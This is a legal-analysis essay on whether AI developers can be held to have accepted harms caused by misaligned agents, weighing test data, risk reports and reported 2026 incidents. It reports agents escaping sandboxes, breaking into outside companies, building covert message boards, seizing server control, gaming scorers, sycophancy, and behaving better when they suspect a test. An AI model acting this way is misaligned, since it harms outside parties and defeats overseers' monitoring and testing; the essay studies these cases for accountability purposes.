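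None of the civil lawyers' proposals makes acceptance easier to prove. The judges in the Berlin racing and ThyssenKrupp cases looked for acceptance of the kind of accident that happened. The expectation that "our agent might injure someone through misalignment" is much too general to meet that test. It may be enough for a duty of care, but it can't prove that a developer was reconciled to a patient's death.

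### What the research says about one company

These dangers are widely known in the industry. In summer 2026, Anthropic ran simulations to look for serious misbehavior by agents, using fourteen models from six developers in the United States and China (Anthropic 2026). It also cited a case outside the laboratory, in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintained open-source software, to try to make him accept a contribution he had rejected. A developer of agents that still did not know of such behavior in late 2026 would be careless.

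Knowing that developers had read the training experiments does little to show whether they accepted a harm or were consciously negligent, carelessly trusting that it wouldn't happen. Evidence helps to distinguish two states of mind only if it is more likely with one than with the other. Suppose nine in ten developers who accept a harm have read the experiments, and so have nine in ten who carelessly trust that it won't happen. Proof that a company's managers had read them then leaves the odds between acceptance and careless trust unchanged. A record of what those managers did after reading might change the odds considerably.

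Suppose a prosecutor shows that Northmoor's executives had read every study described here. She could prove that they knew agents sometimes break rules they seemed to follow in tests, and she could use the Google result to challenge any claim that they had relied on clean logs. But this evidence would not show that they expected their own agent to get into a stranger's database, or that they had decided to sell it even if it did.

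## What developers measured before release, and what small rates mean at scale

A developer's tests of its own model are better evidence of what its managers expected than published research, because they examine the product it is about to sell. The tests are also dated, so a court can compare them with the later decision to release the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have published parts of these records. In each case, the company released the model after results that looked mostly good.

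### The update that felt slightly off

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model that many people used through ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

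OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. Engineers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

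Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of math, coding and general behavior. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried it and mostly liked it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance. Experienced employees also spent time talking to the model. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some worried about a change in tone, and some said the behavior "felt" slightly off.

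OpenAI had to choose between favorable test results and its testers' unease, and it launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

Judging by this account, OpenAI was careless at worst. The warning was vague, nobody had linked it to an injury, and managers had data supporting their decision. They also withdrew the update within days. But OpenAI wrote the account itself and did not identify who made the decision or what else they had read.

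The A/B test was the weak point in the company's reasoning. It measured whether users liked the model, and people often like flattery, so the good result did little to distinguish a better model from a more flattering one. If a tester had written, "It agrees with people who are about to do something dangerous," and a manager had replied by citing the user ratings, the manager's trust would have had almost no basis. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone wrote such a warning, and a court should not treat a feeling that something is off as equivalent to a specific warning.

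The same evidence could count more heavily against OpenAI at a later launch. In May 2025 the company promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B tests looked good. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, American plaintiffs can't use repairs made after an injury to prove that the defendant was at fault. The rule doesn't cover repairs or promises made before the injury. If OpenAI overrode similar doubts in 2026 and someone was hurt, a plaintiff could argue that the company already knew such doubts can point to real problems.

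### From 39 percent to 3.1

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026, for something much closer to the fault in Northmoor's fictional coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, a version with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

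Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain it, and deliberately weakened the containment. It then counted how often the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5, another recent model, and 39 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from Mythos 5.2 as low.

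A plaintiff who multiplied 3.1 percent by the number of tasks customers run would get an absurdly high figure, because Anthropic had made escape unusually easy. Rates in ordinary use can be far lower. In a September 2026 document on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions it monitored. It said the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases and had no aim of its own. The 0.01 percent limit is one in 10,000, the same as Northmoor's rate. The two Anthropic figures concern different models and may concern different actions, so nobody can convert one into the other.

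The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent is more informative than either number alone. If the scenarios were comparable, the new model broke out less than a tenth as often as Mythos 5. A developer that measures a specific danger in one model and finds much less of it in the next has reason to trust the second more, but it can't claim to be unaware of the danger that remains.

The 39 percent figure may also matter for judging how Anthropic handled Mythos 5 itself, depending on when the company knew it. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of that model's system card, the document describing its safety tests, to give the alignment risk as "very low" instead of "low", matching the detailed assessment. A comparison published in November shows that Anthropic knew the figure by then, but not whether anyone there knew it in June. If Anthropic first ran the sandbox test after releasing Mythos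 5, the result can't count against the release, though it could count against keeping the model in use without changes.

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from Anthropic's models "very low, but not fully negligible". By September 2026, after several incidents, Anthropic had raised its rating to low. Lawyers could cite the change as evidence that the company was not indifferent to the risk, or as a written record that it saw more risk than before.

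The "low" rating deserves only limited weight, for two reasons. It concerns catastrophic or other high-stakes behavior, so it gives managers no reason to trust that an agent won't delete a small firm's records. It is also partly a matter of judgment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk remained low, but described such assessments as "a function of vibes". He wrote that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides whether the new model has crossed a line. A threshold fixed in advance would be stronger evidence. If a company had written in June that it would not release any model that broke out in more than 5 percent of scenarios, a court would have a reason to believe that its managers' trust depended on the result.

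### An outside reviewer's doubts

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the reasoning behind an earlier rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the models probably had no strong hidden capabilities and that the misbehavior Anthropic knew about would do little harm in expectation. It considered undetected severe misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer never intended, very unlikely. It also argued that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining risk.

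Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the safeguards and the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

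Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, which makes their criticism easier to believe.

The reviewers agreed with the conclusion but doubted the grounds for it, and courts also need to assess conclusion and grounds separately when they judge trust. For the July models, a defendant in Anthropic's position could say that independent experts had shared its estimate. That would help less with later models, because the experts relied mainly on the models' limited capability. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. As models improve, a developer that wants to keep calling the risk "low" needs other grounds, such as better monitoring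 or a better way of detecting misalignment.

Anthropic had received related criticism before. In March 2026, METR (2026) warned that models' awareness of being tested might weaken the company's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates AI research. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

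A prosecutor could present this as a series of warnings to a company that kept releasing models. But Anthropic gave the reviewers its internal report, let them publish their objections and listed test awareness among the limitations of its own August report, which is close to the opposite of wilful blindness. Still, admitting a weakness doesn't fix it, and each further review makes it harder to say that managers overlooked the problem. METR's objections, however, were very general. They concerned whether Anthropic could rule out catastrophe, so a manager who read them would not have foreseen any particular accident.

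### When a model suspects a test

A model that distinguishes tests from real use has what researchers call evaluation awareness, or test awareness. It may write in its reasoning that a situation looks artificial, or it may give no sign. If it behaves better when it detects a test, its test results make it look safer than it is.

Mythos 5.2 illustrates the difficulty. In UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), researchers reported that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model suspects a test in 96 of 100 scenarios and breaks out in 2 percent of those, but breaks out in 30 percent of the scenarios where it suspects nothing. Its measured rate is

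0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 30% ≈ 3.1%

A model that behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test could also produce the overall figure of 3.1 percent. A developer couldn't tell the two models apart from that figure, although one of them would be about ten times as dangerous in a setting that never looked like a test. Anthropic's sandbox test and the British test were separate, so this calculation does not estimate how Mythos 5.2 behaves.

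Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. That experiment is more useful than counting how often models mention being tested, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. Counting has also become less reliable. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized 80 percent of evaluations, up from 72 percent for the previous model, but mentioned this awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. A developer that finds few such remarks in its logs therefore can't conclude that the model mistook its tests for real use.

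Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 British test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the British institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models being more aware of being evaluated. An improvement from training should carry over to customers, but one that came from awareness may disappear once the model is at work.

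Suspicion of being tested does not always make a model behave better. In the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, a model that mistook real companies for part of a simulation had less reason to hold back. Real work can also look like a test, and the good behavior might then continue. So a developer can't correct its test figures by a fixed amount.

Apollo Research (2026) argued that test awareness makes evaluations weaker evidence, and that the problem becomes harder to detect as models become more capable. The British researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) raised a similar concern about oversight in general. Their paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

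A court should give a clean result less weight when the developer had reason to think the model would pass even if it misbehaved in real use. The result still counts for something, because a model that misbehaves even when it suspects it is being tested is worse than one that doesn't. The developer's response is likely to be more revealing than the score. It could make the scenarios more realistic, suppress the model's awareness of being tested and repeat the test, or compare the results with logs from real use. A developer that knows its model recognizes nearly every test, but relies on the clean score alone, has much weaker grounds for trusting the model than such a score would normally provide.

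### One overreach in ten thousand, ten million times a day

Northmoor found that its agent exceeded its permissions once in 10,000 test tasks. If customers now run 10 million tasks a day and the rate stays the same, the agent will exceed its permissions about 1,000 times a day. Most of these cases will be harmless, such as opening a file the agent did not need. If one in 10,000 of them does serious harm, Northmoor should expect one serious harm every ten days on average, or about 36 a year.

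The chance of getting through the year without any is tiny. When there are very many opportunities for a rare event, and each is independent of the others, the probability that the event never happens is approximately

P(none) = e^−λ

where λ is the expected number of events and e is about 2.718. With λ = 36.5, the chance of a year without serious harm is about 1 in 7 quadrillion. Safeguards that cut the rate tenfold bring λ down to 3.65, which leaves a 2.6 percent chance of none. A hundredfold cut would leave 69 percent.

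| Northmoor's position | Expected serious harms a year | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 36.5 | Practically zero |
| Safeguards that halve the rate | 18.25 | About 1 in 80 million |
| Safeguards that cut the rate tenfold | 3.65 | 2.6% |
| Safeguards that cut it a hundredfold | 0.365 | 69% |
| Safeguards that either remove the harm or do nothing, with equal probability | 18.25 | About 50% |

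The last row describes a developer who is 50 percent confident that the safeguards work. Nobody is hurt if they work, but serious harm is almost certain if they don't, so the overall chance of harm is about 50 percent. Running more tasks barely changes that figure, because every task depends on the same safeguards.

This developer expects as many harms on average as one whose safeguards are sure to halve the rate. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that bets with the same expected value can seem very different to people because their outcomes vary so much. If the only legal test is whether harm was practically certain, the developer who knows its safeguards are mediocre meets it, but the one gambling on its safeguards does not.

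The gambler doesn't have a good claim to careless trust either, because she gave even odds that dozens of people would suffer serious harm. She may have hoped that nobody would, but the German court in the Berlin racing case required serious rather than vague trust. Her best defense would be that the risk was justified, or that she planned to watch the agent closely and stop it at the first sign of failure.

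Monitoring could soon show the developer whether the safeguards work. If they were useless, Northmoor would expect a serious harm every ten days. A developer who was initially 50 percent confident in the safeguards should therefore be about 95 percent confident after 30 days without a serious harm. After a single serious harm, she should abandon the belief that they removed the danger. Both conclusions assume that she would notice the harm. In a study of models that cheat on tests, UK AISI treated the rate its monitor detected as a lower bound because the monitor might have missed some attempts. Northmoor's logs might also miss harms, so their count should be treated as a lower bound too.

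The figure of 36.5 is also very uncertain, because Northmoor had seen only one overreach in 10,000 tasks before release. The standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. If one overreach in 10,000 does serious harm, Northmoor could expect between roughly 1 and 200 serious harms a year. At the low end, it would have about a 40 percent chance of causing none. With only one overreach observed, the company also had no measurement of how often overreaches do serious harm.

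More testing before release would not have established how often the agent causes serious harm. The assumed rate is 1 in 100 million tasks. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is lower, Northmoor would need to run about 300 million test tasks without a serious harm, as many as its customers run in a month. In practice, it learns the rate from customers' use after it starts selling the agent. On release day, its executives could therefore foresee a wide range of possible outcomes, which narrowed as customers' logs came in.

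A prosecutor would also have to show that someone multiplied the rate of overreach by the daily volume of use. Any competent executive could have done this in a minute, which is strong evidence of foreseeability, but it does not prove that these executives realized "one in 10,000" meant 1,000 overreaches a day. A slide from the release meeting showing the daily figure would be stronger evidence of that than an expert's calculation at trial.

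### Why near-certainty is not usually intent

American tort law can treat knowledge as intent. Under section 1 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow, a person intends a consequence if he acts either to bring it about or knowing that it is substantially certain to result. In the standard example, *Garratt v. Dailey* (Washington State, 1955), a five-year-old boy moved a garden chair just as a woman was about to sit down, and she fell and broke her hip. The state's Supreme Court held that he could have committed battery without wanting to hurt her if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been.

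Read literally, this rule would make Northmoor and almost every other large business an intentional wrongdoer. The official commentary on section 1 discusses a railroad company, a knife maker and a landowner who puts up a high-rise building. All of them can be sure that someone will eventually be hurt, but none of them intends the injuries. The commentary would therefore limit the substantial-certainty test to harm that the defendant knows will happen to a particular person, or to someone in a small group in one place.

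Kenneth Simons, an American law professor, defended this distinction in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). He distinguished knowing that an act will harm a particular person from statistical knowledge, which is knowing that an activity will almost certainly harm someone, but not whom or when. He thought the law is usually right to treat statistical knowledge less severely.

One good reason is that the statistical certainty of causing harm grows with the size of the business. Suppose a small rival of Northmoor sells an agent that is 100 times more likely to do serious harm on each task, but its customers run only 1,000 tasks a day. The rival should expect 0.365 serious harms a year, which gives it a 31 percent chance of causing at least one. If near-certainty were enough for intent, Northmoor would be an intentional wrongdoer but its more dangerous rival would not. Northmoor could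 also avoid that label by splitting itself into a thousand smaller companies, without making anybody safer.

Not knowing who the victim will be can't fully explain the leniency toward statistical knowledge. Imagine a dairy that learns that one bottle in a batch of a million contains poison, but can't tell which. Destroying the batch would be expensive, so the dairy ships it, and a stranger dies. The victim was anonymous and each customer ran a risk of one in a million, yet few people would compare the dairy with a knife maker. A knife has to be sharp to be useful, whereas nobody benefits from the poison. The dairy also knew of a specific fault in a specific batch and could have protected everyone by destroying it. The leniency seems to depend on an unstated assumption that the remaining danger comes with a useful activity and that the defendant has already dealt with the rest.

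Courts have found substantial certainty in business cases where the danger was narrow and a safeguard was available. Injured workers in the United States usually receive fixed compensation and can't sue their employer unless it intended the injury. In *Laidlow v. Hariton Machinery* (2002), the New Jersey Supreme Court let a worker take such a claim to a jury after an unguarded rolling mill crushed his hand. For years the employer had kept the mill's safety guard tied up for convenience, putting it in place only when government inspectors visited. Nobody had been hurt on the mill before, but the court did not treat that as decisive. The worker and a colleague had both reported close calls. The case involved one machine, a handful of operators and an available guard, so it differs greatly from that of a model performing ten million tasks a day in unknown places.

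### A developer that can turn the rate down

AI developers' ability to reduce or end the danger is not a reason to treat them less leniently than railroads, because railroads can do this too. Northmoor can retrain its agent, make it ask before using a password, or switch it off for everyone, just as a railroad can slow its trains or stop running them. Being able to reduce a risk doesn't make the harm any more certain, and mostly affects whether running the risk was justified.

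The availability of a cheap safeguard changes which harms the company can excuse by saying that some accidents are inevitable. In the example, the safeguard that cuts harms tenfold would prevent about 33 of the 36.5 serious harms expected each year. If it is cheap and Northmoor rejects it, the usefulness of coding agents can excuse at most the three or four harms that would have happened anyway. The other 33 resemble the poisoned bottle, because Northmoor could have removed the danger and kept the product.

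The civil-law categories lead to a similar conclusion through different reasoning. Conscious negligence requires trust that the harm will not happen. An executive who has seen the figure of 36.5 and believes it can't honestly say she trusted that nobody would be hurt. She can correctly say that she expected any given task to go well, since 99,999,999 in 100 million do. That would be good enough if she were deciding about one task, but at release she is deciding about billions. The idea of permitted risk keeps the makers of cars and knives from having accepted every injury, but a developer that turned down a cheap safeguard may no longer be able to rely on that idea.

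Developers also differ from builders and railroads in how often they can reconsider. Northmoor could decide every morning whether to leave the agent running. Without safeguards, the chance of at least one serious harm is 10 percent over the next day, 95 percent over 30 days and practically 100 percent over a year. Whether the company "knew" that harm was coming therefore depends on the period a court chooses. One day is too short, because no company makes a fresh decision about its product each day, and over so short a period it would never count as knowing. A year is too long if new reports arrive every week. The sensible period runs from one real decision to the next, such as between monthly safety reviews. An executive who saw the figures at one review and left the agent running until the next was about 95 percent sure that someone would be hurt in between. With the tenfold safeguard in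 place, that figure falls to 26 percent.

Even at 95 percent, the commentary to section 1 would count against the plaintiff, because the victims could be anyone. But a developer can learn more from its logs than a railroad can from its accident statistics. Suppose the logs show that most of Northmoor's overreaches occur at 12 customers who keep passwords to other companies' databases in old files, and that two of those databases have already lost records. The company could then identify the businesses in danger and estimate when the next loss would come. Its knowledge would be more than statistical, and close to that of an employer who hears about near misses on one machine. It could also protect those businesses by restricting the agent for the 12 customers.

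## What OpenAI and others knew before their agents broke into outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About six weeks earlier, OpenAI staff had seen agents get onto the internet without permission. OpenAI has since published the dates, so a court could compare what its employees knew at each point with what they did next, as German judges did with the leather-spray directors.

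The incident happened during internal testing that involved no customers. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. When it first disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards so that the test would show their full ability. It had also tried to cut them off from the internet.

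### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's technical report of August 26 traces the trouble to a server that supplied software packages to agents in training and testing. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the server became an unplanned message board. By May 26, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through it. The same day, agents in an unrelated project used six publicly available Hugging Face login tokens and created a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode was connected to the July break-in.

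Investigators pieced much of this together afterwards, and a court would have to separate those findings from what people knew in May. OpenAI's account of what its staff observed at the time is narrower than the later findings.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and some disallowed internet access | The route to the internet stayed open |
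| June 27 | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and found agents using the server to swap messages and move through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5–6 | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the server | They took it offline, revoked credentials, blocked the known routes and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | The repairs were in place | OpenAI resumed testing |
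| July 11–13 | Nobody had noticed the break-in at Hugging Face | Testing continued |
| July 19–20 | An alert led staff to the agents, and then to Hugging Face | They stopped ExploitGym and told Hugging Face |

During the break-in, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off and announced the intrusion on July 16, before either company knew whose agents they were. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe. This is good evidence that the employees who made contact had not considered that OpenAI's agents might be the intruders, but weaker evidence about whoever had approved the restart ten days earlier.

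### A warning that stalled and an alert that someone dismissed

The programmer Willison (2026) could see how a company might miss "a tiny subset of your training agents" leaving each other messages in filenames. That is a fair explanation of why nobody noticed the messages sooner, but it doesn't explain what happened after a team noticed them. Agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to is also a more obvious fault than odd filenames.

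Still, the late-May warning is weak evidence of acceptance. It was specific about what the agents had done, but the most likely consequence was that they would look up answers, which spoils a test without hurting anyone. No published evidence shows that someone at OpenAI weighed the danger to outsiders and decided to take the risk. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) blames weaknesses in how the company responded to early warnings and passed them on. If this warning never got beyond the people who noticed it, that points to carelessness rather than acceptance.

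The delay may still have mattered a good deal. The prototype was in training during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open. When testing resumed in July, agents running on the prototype set up a new message board within about a day. If someone had closed the server in May, the model might never have learned to use it that way.

June 27 is worse for OpenAI because this time somebody made a decision. Responders knew which test was responsible and that agents were moving through the network. They could have stopped the run, and nothing published suggests that the run was urgent. A defense lawyer would reply that alerts about hacking are normal during a hacking test, and that the responders may have thought the activity was still contained. They also didn't know that agents had taken administrator control of the server on June 26, which OpenAI's staff discovered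 only on July 5.

On-call staff left a run going on June 27, but a different run reached Hugging Face. OpenAI took the server down on July 5, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face started work after the restart. It is therefore hard to treat the June advice as the decision that caused the harm, though it helps show what people at OpenAI knew when they made the later decision.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary it published the same day it wrote that they "should have". The second wording is closer to an admission of carelessness, but neither is an admission that anyone was reconciled to a break-in. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, wrote that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. Those are different faults, because someone who misses a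 warning hasn't foreseen anything, while someone who understands it and does nothing may have accepted what follows.

### Two readings of the restart

A prosecutor would concentrate on July 7, when OpenAI resumed the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server. By then, people at the company had also seen agents reach the internet and move through its network. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an inquiry with the research group Redwood Research, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents when it resumed, and many ran for days. The safeguards against hacking were still off. OpenAI was already monitoring models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding, but not in these tests. OpenAI's repairs blocked routes that agents had already used but did not make the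 agents less inclined to look for others.

The prosecutor could add some arithmetic. Suppose OpenAI ran 20,000 agents and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a new way out. It should then have expected two escapes, and if the agents' chances were independent, the probability of at least one was

1 − e^−2 ≈ 86%

Because agents could share what they found, one escape might be enough for all of them. If the rate were a hundred times lower, the figure would be about 2 percent, so it depends heavily on a rate that nobody had measured. But no one could judge the repair by asking whether a typical agent would get past it.

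The defense would point out that OpenAI tried to fix the problem. Its responders took down a server that many research projects relied on, removed a shared credential, blocked the vulnerable paths, limited what agents could ask the server to do and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, although it is unclear whether anyone was watching. When agents got out again, they used a different, previously unknown flaw. The leather-spray directors kept selling after several remedies had failed, whereas OpenAI had tried one and had no sign yet that it wasn't working.

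The danger to OpenAI itself also helps the defense, because it makes it easier to believe that the company's staff trusted the repair. The agents had already crashed one of OpenAI's servers, and later in July they reached 956 of its stored secrets. Even a company that didn't care about harming outsiders would want to keep such agents out of its own network.

On the published facts, the defense has the better argument. Acceptance requires that someone foresaw an attack of this kind on an outside company and went ahead, reconciled to it. OpenAI says that the existence of the message board, and the significance of agents communicating, were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. If that is right, they restarted the test without understanding its most alarming feature. That was careless, and if they did see some danger to outsiders, it was conscious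 negligence.

But OpenAI's statement covers only the message board. OpenAI doesn't say that those leaders were unaware of the disallowed internet access, only that its broader implications "were not yet understood". Anyone who knew that agents had already been online without permission, and was about to restart a hacking test, could easily foresee that the agents might break into a real company. The case for acceptance therefore depends heavily on whether the person who approved the restart had heard what happened in late May. Courts rarely find acceptance by combining what different employees knew, so the internal team's knowledge would not be enough.

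### What the training had rewarded

OpenAI later found that its training had encouraged some of this conduct. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned the reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time stamp. The site didn't let it set the time, so it gave itself administrator rights and changed it. This sort of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype. Serious cases of agents sharing data without permission also rose sharply.

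OpenAI made the finding by going back through old records after the incident, so it is better evidence of why the break-in happened than of what anyone had accepted. It shows at most what the company could have discovered before the July 7 decision if it had looked, which bears on foreseeability. OpenAI knew about the finding when making any decision after August.

OpenAI could have noticed sooner that some tasks may have been impossible, which contributed to the misbehavior. ExploitGym had warned of this, and 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that training has made very persistent tends to look for another way when it cannot succeed honestly. Proving that a task is impossible is hard, but OpenAI could have rewarded agents for reporting that they were stuck without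 needing that proof.

Monitoring was the more obvious precaution. OpenAI says its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitors it had in July would probably have done worse, since the company has improved them using what it learned from the incident. Clearer limits might also have helped. In later experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack out-of-scope systems when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software setup that its customers get. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company's report left out the exact instructions for the July tests, so readers cannot judge how firmly it had told agents to stay within bounds.

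Developers are right to test dangerous abilities before release. That helps to justify running ExploitGym with the hacking safeguards off, because the safeguards would have hidden what OpenAI wanted to measure. But it doesn't justify running the test unmonitored, because a monitor that alerts a person when an agent leaves the test wouldn't interfere with the measurement.

### Limits of the outside inquiry

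METR and Redwood Research sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI set the study period, June 26 to July 13, and almost all the transcripts they read dated from July 7 or later. Their scope excluded the events of May, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the researchers stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

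The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read in the time available, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. These agents made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time, and the researchers could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. They also admitted that, while drafting and editing, they had kept in mind that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stood by their conclusions.

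Their work still corrected OpenAI's first account, given on July 21, which described agents stealing the solutions to the test. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers within hours and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The check they were trying to get past did not exist in OpenAI's version. A company's first explanation can be honest and still get the cause wrong, so a court should be slow to rely on it.

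However, the inquiry examined the agents' reasoning, and a court would need evidence of how the managers reasoned. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, but this did not establish when the researchers had learned of it or whom they had told. Emails, incident tickets and the approval of the restart would be better evidence of the managers' reasoning than more transcripts.

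### A connection nobody knew was open

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking its own records. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations in 6 of 141,006 test runs. These tests were hacking exercises too. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests, had left a connection open.

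The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in its written reasoning that its target was real but kept going, and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

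Before July 23, Anthropic was in a different position from OpenAI, because neither it nor Irregular knew the connection was open. A man who fires a gun he believes is unloaded may be badly careless, but he has not accepted that he will shoot someone. Anthropic has conceded that it could have checked the connections before testing and watched the logs during it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the incidents partly on two tendencies that the company had already described in its models' safety documents. The models reasoned around inconvenient evidence, and they were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Human reviewers had also dismissed some warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms. Anthropic therefore knew that its models could be reckless, but it did not know that they were online, and a developer would have to suspect both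 to count as accepting these break-ins.

In the British government's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected outsiders. UK AISI had connected the model to the internet on purpose, which Anthropic describes as the institute's standard practice at the time. The testers in this case therefore couldn't say they thought the model was sealed off, and would have to explain why they trusted it to stay within the exercise.

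According to CNN (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026) and The Indian Express (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026), Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The break-ins alone don't show whether staff at either company had accepted the harm, hoped it wouldn't happen or never thought of it. Determining that would require a record of earlier warnings and how staff responded to them.

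### When one incident becomes a warning of the next

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts for METR in August came across a fourth break-in that the July search had missed. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

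An accident can serve as a warning only once people learn of it. Anthropic received its first warning in July, from OpenAI. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the January break-in until August, so it could not have put anyone on notice before the next ones, the earliest of which date from April. A prosecutor might present these as four warnings that Anthropic ignored, but that would overlook when Anthropic learned of them.

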